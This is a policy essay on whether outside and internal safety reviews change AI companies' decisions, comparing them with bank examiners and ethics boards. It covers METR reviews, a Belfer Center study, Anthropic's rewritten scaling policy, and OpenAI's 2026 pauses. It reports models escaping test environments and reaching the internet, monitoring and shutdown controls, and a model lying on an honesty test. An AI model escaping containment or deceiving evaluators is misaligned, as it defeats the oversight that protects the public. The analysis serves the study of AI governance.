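Beim conducted his interviews after a crisis that nearly everybody had failed to prevent, when it was easy to blame deference. Some of the problems he heard about had little to do with the banks. Examiners were afraid to contradict their own superiors, and the search for consensus inside the New York Fed watered down their findings. An evaluator could have the same problem if its managers softened a report before Anthropic saw it.

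METR can publish its findings, so other researchers can challenge a timid conclusion, whereas these examiners' findings about a bank are normally confidential by law. But METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, while bank regulators can impose penalties. The regulators' authority also varies with policy. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reports that in August 2026 two US regulators made it harder for examiners to criticise banks, saying they wanted attention on material financial risks rather than process and documentation.

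Short visits give evaluators less time to befriend the people they assess, but they may not prevent capture. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks and Apollo's four months, while the New York Fed employee noticed capture after three weeks. An evaluator who leaves within three weeks may not yet have learned where to look.

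## Whether findings change decisions

An evaluator can be independent, look in the right place and write an accurate report without changing any decision. Suppose a cardiologist with no ties to the sponsor warns a hospital's ethics board that the trial's two weeks without a blood-pressure drug is dangerous for patients who have had a stroke. If the board thanks him, files his letter and approves the trial unchanged, his warning has not made those patients any safer.

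The board may have had a good answer, for instance that the trial already excludes people who have had strokes. The board doesn't have to accept every finding, but somebody with power over the decision has to be able to act on it. Otherwise the review is ritual, however careful the reviewer was. Hiring better reviewers would not help, because the problem arises after they finish their work.

### From a finding to a changed decision

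Suppose outside testers discover that an AI company's filter against questions about biological weapons stops working when people write in Welsh. The finding makes nobody safer until the company acts on it. A particular person there has to be responsible for deciding what to do and then respond, perhaps with a better filter, tighter limits on who can use the model, or a written reason for changing nothing. Someone other than the engineers who built the fix should check it by trying the Welsh questions again. Someone should also check again months later, because a new version of the model may have brought the problem back.

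Ownership of a finding can fail when nobody knows who has the authority to act on it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lack clear decision authority. Ownership can also fail when the testers have no contact with the company. METR lists 15 published evaluations of particular models. It carried out three of them, all on Chinese models, without any company involvement, so nobody at those companies had agreed to receive the results.

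*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes a formal procedure for checking how a company responds to an outside verifier's findings. The verifier would give its full report to both the company and the body that oversees verifiers. The company would then document what it did in response and why. Finally, the verifier would retest the system, including for new problems caused by the fix.

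METR came fairly close to following up in early 2026. It reviewed the February 11 version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then a version from March 3, and explained how its two reviews differed. Readers could tell from this whether METR's criticisms still applied to the newer text, but not whether Anthropic had changed anything about the model.

### How often companies document a response

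Stephen Casper and three co-authors tried to measure what outside findings lead to in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published on November 18, 2026. They collected evaluations that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, then narrowed down the findings in stages.

| What the researchers counted | Number |
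|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings: test results about an identifiable model or developer that may pose a credible safety hazard, judged by developers' own frameworks | 211 |
| Findings that met criteria for significant risk, which the researchers had set in advance | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings without a specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 (86%) |

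The largest cut, from 1,120 findings to 211, leaves out results that were reassuring or that did not concern any particular company's model, and nobody would expect a company to respond to those. Using the developers' own frameworks to decide what counts as a hazard also seems fair, since it holds each company to its own definition of danger.

For 25 of the 179 significant-risk findings, the researchers found a specific mitigation that the company had publicly described and explicitly connected to the finding. A mitigation could be, for example, a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access.

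A company could fail to meet this demanding definition without ignoring the finding. Its engineers might fix the Welsh problem but not announce the fix, because describing it would help people get around the new filter. They might announce it without crediting the testers. They might have good evidence that a different safeguard already blocks the dangerous answers. And since the researchers judged whether a response was proportionate, some companies may have taken smaller steps that they considered enough.

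Poor reporting makes these cases hard to tell apart. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes public reporting on outside audits as inconsistent, even within a single company. Companies' system cards often mention outside evaluators but give few details of what they did. A company may therefore have responded to a finding even if no response is recorded.

The study could also overstate how much outside testers influence companies. A company might credit a tester with a safeguard that it had already planned, or announce one that doesn't work. And because the study covers only published reports, it could miss serious problems that testers reported privately, whether the company fixed them before a release or ignored them.

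The 86% is the share of cases in which the public cannot see that a company did something specific about the warning, not the share of serious warnings that companies ignored. Casper and his co-authors similarly conclude only that there is little public evidence of companies responding consistently in ways that others can verify.

Even so, the figure is hard to dismiss. A company could write "we strengthened our filter after outside testers found a weakness" without telling attackers much. Companies that have acted on a warning also have a reason to advertise it, so silence is weak evidence that a company didn't act. But a lawyer may not want the company to admit that outsiders found a weakness.

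The Belfer Center researchers found some uptake in policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, or 19%, but only one case involved binding government action. They recommend formal rules for how companies respond to findings and how the results are verified, modelled on oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance.

More detailed public reports would also help. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that evaluators can publish recommendations, and developers can publish replies, with either a short summary or a detailed report. Only the detailed report gives readers much basis for judging whether the company's plans would solve the problem. But it takes more work and may expose weaknesses in the company's systems.

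### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

Employees can find problems too, and they may be better placed than outsiders to stop work. OpenAI stopped some of its most important work twice in 2026. The company has said what prompted each stoppage, but it is less clear how much its risk reviews contributed.

In August, OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down: the model's escape in the Hugging Face incident, and early signs that GPT-6 Astra might be at the Critical level. Only the evidence about Astra came from assessing a model against the framework.

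OpenAI began making changes right after the incident, before it had reached any conclusion about Astra. It paused all jobs in its research clusters in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. Staff then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume. A significant number of jobs involving Astra were still on hold on August 18.

OpenAI's account links one change directly to a finding. Its monitoring had focused on models used by staff and the largest training runs, and had not covered every job in which a model used tools. After the incident, OpenAI extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. When staff determined on August 7 that Astra might have critical cyber abilities, OpenAI required monitoring of all of Astra's tool use. If the system now flags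 a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the on-call teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm; otherwise, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The cause of the two-week pause in reinforcement learning is less certain. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, linked it to the escaped model. The escape had shown that the test environments were weak, so OpenAI might have paused to repair them even if Astra had done badly on every cyber test. OpenAI may also have made the pause longer because of the evidence about Astra. It presented the two reasons together, and outsiders have no good way to tell how much each one mattered.

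On August 19, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had not said when its largest training run would resume, and that its formal review of the incident was still pending.

In the second pause, from September 20 to October 1, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Once again, an incident rather than a risk review prompted the pause. The August controls should have made such an incident less likely, since OpenAI had said then that it was cutting riskier work off from the internet. Either the controls did not yet cover this model or they failed. Still, OpenAI treated a limited breach as serious enough to stop work.

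During that pause, OpenAI wrote that it should require structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November it was training models without an internet connection. According to 日本時事新聞, a job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and staff can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The September breach probably prompted or sped up some of these measures, since they fit it so closely. But OpenAI had begun isolating its research systems in August, so it might have introduced some of them anyway.

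METR also tested OpenAI's internal monitoring from outside. OpenAI has since extended the monitoring to more of its work, but it was already doing so by August 18.

Constantin reported that OpenAI shelved a launch in October over failed safety tests. This may be the best evidence that a review changed a decision, but we would still need to know which tests the model failed, what the company changed, and whether the model passed when staff ran the tests again.

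Anthropic did not pause in August. It maintained that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* adds that Anthropic supported this claim with a 186-page risk report. A real review can end in a decision to carry on, but whether that decision is safe depends largely on whether the review's conclusions were right.

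### Anthropic's research speed and its threshold

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. A company that crosses it may have less time to notice and fix problems between model generations. Anthropic covered this risk in its February and August 2026 reports, and METR reviewed both, so we can follow one disagreement for most of a year.

In May, METR (2026) concluded that the February report did not adequately support Anthropic's position. Part of the evidence was a survey about how staff used the models, which METR thought revealed little about the overall risk because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. METR's earlier research had also shown that people answering such surveys are poor at estimating how much AI helps them.

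In the public version of the August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

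Using the private figures, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but readers couldn't tell from it how close that estimate was to the threshold. In its November 5 review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold, which serves as an early warning.

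This review came too late to affect the decision Anthropic had explained in August. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a lighter review published on October 20, also came too late. Reviews of a finished report can mainly influence a later one. It is hard to tell whether METR's criticism in May influenced the next report, because Anthropic might have improved its evidence anyway as the threshold came closer.

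METR also published its own assessment on the same day as its November review. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's performance data, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other labs. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change.

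METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. On a simple reading, AI alone would then have raised the pace by a factor of about 1.8, slightly under the threshold. The uncertainty is much larger than that gap, and METR acknowledged that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted had several plausible interpretations. Two careful groups could therefore disagree, from the same data, about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

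Anthropic's position changed within days. On November 2, it told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, though it had not found that any current model exceeded it, according to a Chinese report by 杨 (2026), *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*. On November 9, it wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On November 10, it announced in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ..." rather than on observations of current models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that the system card and the filing can both be right, because the card is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

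METR published its assessment five days before the announcement, but the assessment may not have caused the announcement. Three days before METR published anything, Anthropic had told investors that it was close to the threshold. Its own researchers had the same data, and expectations about future models could have settled the question without METR. A company preparing to sell shares also has a legal reason to disclose such a development, since investors can sue over a misleading prospectus.

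METR may still have influenced Anthropic in private. Its team had been examining the company's data since August, and Anthropic must have read the assessment before publication to redact it. Conversations during those weeks could have affected even the November 2 filing. To find out, we would need Anthropic's internal estimates from before and after METR presented its results. The Belfer Center researchers would not count the announcement as a documented response to METR, because the sentence that makes it does not credit METR and a declaration isn't a mitigation.

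Anthropic's declaration that it has met the threshold also doesn't oblige anyone outside the company to do anything. On November 2, the company said that it had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight and understanding, and that it was considering changing its policy to preserve human control. Whether the finding has consequences will depend on whether Anthropic acts on these intentions and whether anyone checks.

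### What ethics boards do with their findings

An ethics board has a big advantage over an outside evaluator of AI models, because a study cannot start until the board is satisfied. If the board asks for a shorter gap between blood-pressure drugs, the investigator has to respond, the board checks the response, and the investigator has a strong reason to answer quickly.

This arrangement helps explain why boards often require changes to a study but rarely reject one outright. Refusing a trial makes little sense if a shorter gap would make it acceptable. In the meetings that Lidz and his colleagues recorded, boards questioned the consent process or asked for changes to it in 88% of reviews. Those requests had consequences, though many may have affected only the wording of a form.

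Boards have much less influence after approval. The member checked that the revised protocol sets a one-week gap, but normally nobody from the board visits the clinic to see whether doctors restart treatment on time. The board relies mostly on what the investigator reports. Before the federal crackdown, the inspector general's 1998 report found that boards did little continuing review of the research they had approved. The current Common Rule no longer requires yearly review for many minimal-risk studies.

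Others may fill part of this gap. Large drug trials often have a separate committee that watches the incoming data and can recommend stopping, and Rosenfeld would leave the daily control of harm to such monitors and to investigators. Revisiting every anonymous survey every year would also waste a board's time. But a board that never learns what happened after approval can't tell whether its changes worked or whether it worried about the right dangers.

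AI companies are in a better position here because they can watch how people use a model after release, and change a filter or withdraw access within hours. But outsiders usually see little of this, whereas a hospital's ethics board at least has a legal right to demand reports from the investigator and stop the trial.

A board's approval rate is informative only if the board has reviewed many studies. Suppose a board doing real review would reject one study in a hundred, even after its staff had sent the worst applications back for repairs. The chance that it would reject none of 300 studies is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so Coast's record of several hundred approvals without a rejection was a reasonable cause for suspicion. A board that had reviewed only 20 studies would have an 82% chance of rejecting none, so a clean record would mean very little.

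The one-in-a-hundred figure is invented, and the real figure depends on how well investigators prepare. A strict board that receives only sound studies could have the same approval rate as a lenient one. The GAO learned more by sending an unsafe plan to three boards than it could have from their approval rates, because it could see how each board handled a plan it should reject.

AI companies release too few major models for anyone to learn much from their approval rates. Even if real review would block one release in ten, a company would have about a 35% chance of approving ten in a row. If a company stopped one launch because of bad test results and recorded what its staff found and changed, that would be better evidence that findings change decisions than ten approvals.

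## Binding rules or discretion: the dispute over Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

A company can try to guarantee that findings have consequences by fixing the consequences in advance. Suppose a hospital forbids any trial from taking patients off blood-pressure drugs for more than seven days at a time. An investigator who wants two weeks might plan two seven-day gaps with one day of treatment between them, which is allowed but hardly any safer. If the hospital instead forbids gaps that are "longer than is safe", the investigator will probably conclude that two weeks is safe. People may be tempted to follow only the letter of a fixed rule, or to reach a convenient judgement when they have discretion. People who write standards for nursing homes face the same choice between rules and discretion.

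Anthropic gave itself much more discretion on February 24, 2026, with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Critics accused the company of breaking a promise. Holden Karnofsky, the employee who led the rewrite, argued that the old promises had been distorting its safety work.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) calls the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's safeguards keep the risk acceptable. Many readers took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. But there was always an exception, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI. At first it covered only an extreme emergency. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to cross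 a threshold without equivalent ones.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the language that implied a pause and stopped listing required safeguards for distant capability levels. The old policy had looked two levels ahead, and its next security standard was meant to stop state-backed hackers from stealing model weights. The new version only recommends that level of security for the industry as a whole. Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had. It explained that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

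In return, Anthropic promised a risk report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. If their approval relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report too.

Anthropic also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that it grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. The company made outside review of a risk report compulsory only when the report covers a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, and the public version is too heavily redacted for readers to judge its conclusions.

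Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. One is when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and can't yet show that the catastrophic risk is contained. The other is when all its competitors at that level can show this and Anthropic can't match them. Neither covers a close race against a rival with weaker safeguards, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers the most likely case.

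Anthropic has revised the new policy four times, as the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* records.

| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 3.1 (April 2, 2026) | Defined the research-speed threshold as a doubling of progress in AI capabilities, not of researchers' productivity; stated that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it |
| 3.2 (April 29) | Gave the Trust its powers over outside review |
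| 3.3 (May 26) | Revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 (July 8) | Narrowed the research-speed threshold; guaranteed fully unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff; required Anthropic to disclose publicly when it redacts a report |

The July change to the research-speed threshold shows how much can depend on a definition. If AI tools doubled the pace of research while a chip shortage halved it, overall progress would look unchanged, and Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend might just continue. That is sensible, but AI could be doing a great deal of the research before the company has to say so.

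### Karnofsky's argument

Karnofsky's case for the rewrite has four steps:

1. The old policy implied safeguards that Anthropic couldn't build in time, such as protection against state-backed hackers.
2. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would therefore have forced a long pause. This would have badly hurt the company and done the public little good, since rivals would have carried on. Staff therefore felt pressure to find that models had not crossed it.
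3. People who consider a requirement unreasonable tend to satisfy its letter and forget its purpose.
4. Ambitious goals that a company can actually reach get more safety work out of it.

Whether the safeguards were out of reach depends on what Anthropic was willing to give up for them. In its announcement of the rewrite, Anthropic cited a RAND Corporation report that found the highest security level it defined was "currently not possible". But the next standard in Anthropic's old policy corresponded to RAND's second-highest level. Karnofsky claims only that the company couldn't reach that level within about two years without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down so much that it would effectively be a pause. A supporter of the old policy could answer that Anthropic was supposed to pause in this situation.

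So the first step depends on whether a company should ever pause alone. Karnofsky expects a long period in which Anthropic can neither show that its models are safe nor convince others that they are dangerous. He thinks that if it paused then, it would look alarmist and its rivals would see an opportunity. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have prompted collective action. In February, neither side could point to a real example of a company pausing alone.

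The evidence for pressure on risk assessments comes mainly from Karnofsky. He described "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he doesn't believe Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. His account is more believable because it was awkward for an employee to admit, but it also supported the change he wanted.

Anthropic's public statements fit his account. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold of being able to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out took judgements "more subjective than we would like". By contrast, it had activated its less burdensome ASL-3 protections while still unsure whether its models needed them. We would expect this pattern if candour gets harder as its consequences become more burdensome, but two cases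 can't establish that. Anthropic also published a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6, so judging the model to be below the threshold did not lead it to skip that analysis.

Even if the pressure was as strong as Karnofsky says, Anthropic could have given the judgement to somebody who wouldn't be harmed by a pause. Instead it reduced the consequences of the judgement. This may make staff more honest, but a finding that doesn't hurt the company may not change what it does either, and then the review is ritual for a different reason. When Anthropic declared in November that it had met its research-speed threshold, it could have been showing the candour Karnofsky hoped for, or the declaration could have been easy to make because no pause depended on it.

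Anthropic's experience with its security standard gives some support to the claim that unreasonable rules lead companies to comply only with the letter of the rules. But achievable rules can have the same effect. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes how xAI promised in August 2025 not to deploy any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, on the grounds that the limit did not apply to coding models. A later model scored 49%, which shows that the limit was achievable, whether that model was really more honest or xAI had worked on it just until it passed.

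Karnofsky's best evidence that achievable goals work is the set of filters Anthropic built against chemical and biological misuse. He believes the company would not have made them so hard to evade without something like its policy, because many teams had to cooperate and a public goal gave them all the same priority. But the next level of safeguards was so daunting and vague that the urgency disappeared.

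But Anthropic built those filters under the old policy, when failure could in principle have stopped a launch. We can't tell whether people worked hard because the goal was reachable or because of that threat. Karnofsky thinks the threat mattered less than the embarrassment of missing a public target backed by the company's leaders. He admits it is an open question whether the roadmap will work as well.

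By April 2, Anthropic had met two roadmap goals, but one of them, launching several unusual security research projects, was easy to meet. A harder goal was to build an internal method for finding ways past its filters that matched or beat all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to look for them. In February, Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" of succeeding. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal on October 6, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run from April to September. This is evidence that a nonbinding goal can go with useful work, though Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result, and might have built the system anyway.

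### The critics and the replies

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects most strongly to Anthropic breaking commitments that people had relied on. He quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, telling a critic that the conditions under which the company committed to pausing were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, a prominent figure in the AI safety community, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. People decided whether to work for Anthropic or support it partly on this basis, and Mowshowitz believes the company benefited from that impression.

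Anthropic's defenders can point to the written exception and to the company's stated right to revise the policy. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the wrong idea. Hubinger maintains that he was describing the policy's limits, not promising that they would never change. Hardly anyone wants Anthropic to keep a bad rule just because it promised to. Habryka himself called the old policy unworkable, and Mowshowitz prefers an open change to a broken promise on the day of a launch. But both think Anthropic should lose trust over the change. If it doesn't, the next company will have little reason to be careful about what it promises.

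Self-grading is a more practical worry. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. In the second part of his review, Mowshowitz makes a similar point about the "strong argument" for safety that Anthropic recommends at each threshold. Anthropic would presumably decide whether its own argument was strong, and a company that badly wants to release a model can always convince itself that the argument is strong enough.

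Karnofsky answers that outside review is still an experiment. He says reviewers would see secret information and could unfairly damage the company, and few qualified organisations have no ties to it. He also expects readers to compare companies' reports and notice a perfunctory one, though they can do this only for the parts they can read. Anthropic has since given the Trust more power over outside reviews and admitted METR's team, which addresses some of the criticism, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide how to respond to a report.

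Williams and Freund also worry that rivals might copy Anthropic's weaker commitments without its new reports. Eleven other companies have adopted frameworks since Anthropic published the first one, many of them modelled on it. There are signs of weakening in the industry. WFAE's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), a short public-radio item from July, mentions a third-party review that found leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. The written summary doesn't identify the reviewers, describe their method or give any figures, so it is weak evidence of how far the companies backed away.

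Gallagher gives more detail, but she writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that has accused several of these companies of violations. Her xAI case and a dispute over Google's testing of an updated model both came before Anthropic's rewrite, so the rewrite can't have caused them. OpenAI's pauses in August and September came after the rewrite, but they suggest caution. So far there is little evidence that Anthropic's example lowered standards at other companies, perhaps because several were already failing to meet them.

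The last major objection is that Anthropic is now free to do nothing. Mowshowitz slightly overstates the case when he complains that the policy has no gate before deployment. The Responsible Scaling Officer must approve relevant releases, but no particular finding obliges that officer to refuse. Karnofsky concedes that a policy that leaves a company free to do the right thing also leaves it free to do nothing. In his view, no wording could make a company do good work if nobody there cared about safety, and such a company would drop a strict rule as soon as it mattered.

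Williams and Freund ended up more positive than they began. They compare three options: pausing and falling behind, keeping the promise and then using the exception, and dropping it openly and adding other measures. They prefer the third. They also suggest smaller promises that Anthropic could have kept whatever its rivals did, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain level. These would have bound the company without risking a years-long pause.

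### Who interprets a written rule

Even a binding rule leaves some discretion to whoever interprets it. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" in cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards at that level against misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

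OpenAI defended itself by saying that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also act on their own over long periods. It also said it had no robust way to test for that ability. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, found the wording unambiguous.

OpenAI may have been honest about what it intended, since people often write rules that are broader than they intend. But if a safeguard applies only when a model has a certain ability, and nobody can reliably test for that ability, the company may never have to apply the safeguard. To be cautious, OpenAI could have treated the model as autonomous until a test showed otherwise.

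No independent body could settle the question before the release. An investigator who thinks a Common Rule requirement doesn't apply to a blood-pressure trial has to persuade the ethics board, and federal regulators can later disagree with the board. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgement calls on what the policy means, and would have made them under a stricter text too.

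Anthropic had also changed a rule before the rewrite. In May 2025, the month it activated its ASL-3 protections, it amended the security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders, arguing that the dangers in question did not depend on such people. That may be right, but a standard doesn't bind a company very tightly if the company can amend it just before having to meet it.

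### A delay that no rule required

In April, Mowshowitz promised to say publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive announced something close to this. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its weights better and improve its alignment. No security incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

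The six-week delay is evidence against the view that a company without a binding rule will never make a serious sacrifice. American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks could matter a great deal. The delay is also hard to reconcile with the original case for the rewrite, which was based on the assumption that one company slowing down on its own would do little good.

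Still, Anthropic chose the length of the delay and announced it afterwards. Outsiders had no published schedule to compare it with, and can't tell whether six weeks was enough or whether the company should have stopped earlier. Since February, OpenAI had paused twice and public concern about AI had grown, so slowing down was probably easier for Anthropic than it would have been earlier in the year.

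Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make later models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes the company's voluntary steps as ones "which we hope to formalize over time". If Anthropic formalizes the wait, it will turn a discretionary practice back into a rule, this time after trying it out.

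### Telling repair from abandonment

The best evidence that Anthropic has repaired its rules would be a risk report with an unwelcome conclusion, which the company then cites as its reason for a delay or restriction. That evidence would be stronger if rivals were not slowing down at the same time. If every report finds the risk acceptable while the models become far more capable, outsiders could reasonably be suspicious, though better safeguards could produce the same pattern.

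Changes to thresholds are easier to track because Anthropic logs them. If the company is revising thresholds to measure danger better, some revisions should make a threshold easier to cross. Repeatedly narrowing thresholds just before models reached them would suggest that the company was avoiding its own rules.

Anthropic should also miss some of its roadmap goals if they are really ambitious. It has said it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it can't achieve it. Adding staff and money after missing a goal would support Karnofsky's theory, while replacing the goal with an easier one would support his critics.

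The November threshold declaration may soon test the rule on outside review. Anthropic based the declaration on models it expects to build, so it could argue that no current model is "highly capable" and that a heavily redacted report still needs no outside review. Or it could commission a review of every section anyway. The 14-day wait will be tested when a rival releases a stronger model and Anthropic's researchers are eager to use a new one of their own.

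## Reforms of ethics review and what they achieved

Universities and governments have been reforming ethics boards for decades, usually to make them faster. Some of these reforms could also improve deliberation. A board that no longer has to read anonymous surveys has more time to discuss whether two weeks without a blood-pressure drug is too long. But it might hold shorter meetings instead, so faster approval isn't evidence of better discussion. Most evaluations have measured only time or cost.

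### Taking simple studies off the agenda

The 2018 revision of the Common Rule ended yearly review for many minimal-risk studies. It also widened the categories of exempt research, which now include many brief and harmless behavioural experiments on consenting adults.

In a survey of 55 IRB directors reported in *A snapshot of U.S. IRB review of COVID-19 research* (Taylor, Serpico and colleagues, 2021), full-board approval took 40.3 days on average, expedited review 20.1 and confirming an exemption 11.7. Making a study exempt instead of expedited might therefore save about eight days, although the exempt studies were presumably simpler to begin with. We can't tell from these averages whether boards gave the remaining studies more thought.

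Even the time that reforms save can be lost elsewhere in the process. Penn State's ethics office sped up its own part, then found that researchers were taking longer over theirs. One of its managers described this at a webinar held by the two federal regulators, OHRP and FDA, and summarised in their *On Differing Approaches to Measuring and Ensuring IRB Effectiveness* (2024).

Britain's Health Research Authority offers proportionate review for studies that raise no material ethical issues. A small subcommittee aims to decide on the application within 21 days, while a full committee may take 60. The subcommittee can refer the study to a full committee if it finds a problem. These time limits are targets, so they don't show how well the full committees use the time they gain.

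In *Chat-IRB*, Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues (2025) suggest giving some of the routine work to language models trained on a board's past decisions and policies. A model could look for missing documents and contradictions before members read the file. In an earlier study of seven research cases, four general-purpose models each noticed several ethical issues, but they also missed some important ones. Porsdam Mann and colleagues worry that members might think less carefully about a study if they believed a model had already reviewed it. They call for pilot studies and have no results yet.

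### One board instead of many

A trial at forty hospitals once needed approval from up to forty boards, all reading much the same file. In 2001 the US National Cancer Institute created a central board for its large cancer trials, so that one review of each trial would cover every hospital that wanted to rely on the board.

*Costs and Benefits of the National Cancer Institute Central Institutional Review Board* (Wagner, Murray and colleagues, 2010) reports a survey of staff at hospitals that used the central board and at hospitals that used their own. Reviews were about 34 days faster with the central board, and research staff spent about six hours less on each one. However, the central board cost about $55,000 a month more than it saved. Hospitals chose whether to join, so the ones that did may have been quicker anyway. The study did not compare the quality of the reviews, because the field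 had no standard definition of quality.

Other studies suggest that the number of boards is only part of the problem. One project needed separate approval from 48 Veterans Affairs facilities, and the median wait fell from 255 days in the first phase to 94 in the second. *Recruitment activities for a nationwide, population-based, group-randomized trial* attributes the drop mainly to an experienced IRB specialist who joined the coordinating center. Most of the wait was for the facilities' research committees, which a central IRB could not have removed because the committees usually had to approve the project before it reached an IRB.

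In one European comparison, central review was slower than local review. *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* followed an observational study of brain injury through the approval systems of many countries. The median wait was 138 days for central approval and 50 for local approval. Some of the difference came from duplication. The median was 189 days where other hospitals still had to carry out an extensive local review after the central one, but it was still 98 days where one approval covered the whole country. Only ten centers with usable data had local review, and countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison shows that central boards don't guarantee speed but not that they cause delay.

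The National Institutes of Health (NIH) began requiring a single board for most of the multi-site studies it funds in January 2018, and the Common Rule followed in January 2020. *Pediatric specific challenges of the single institutional review board mandate*, published two years later, describes data on the benefits as scarce.

IFP considers the early experience a success. It cites INVESTED, a trial of flu vaccines in heart patients, in which hospitals that gave up their own review got approval in 81 days on average, compared with 121. But IFP also writes that every institution except the central one gave up its review, so it is unclear which hospitals took 121 days. The hospitals that switched also had higher costs and more paperwork at first, and some still did parts of their own review.

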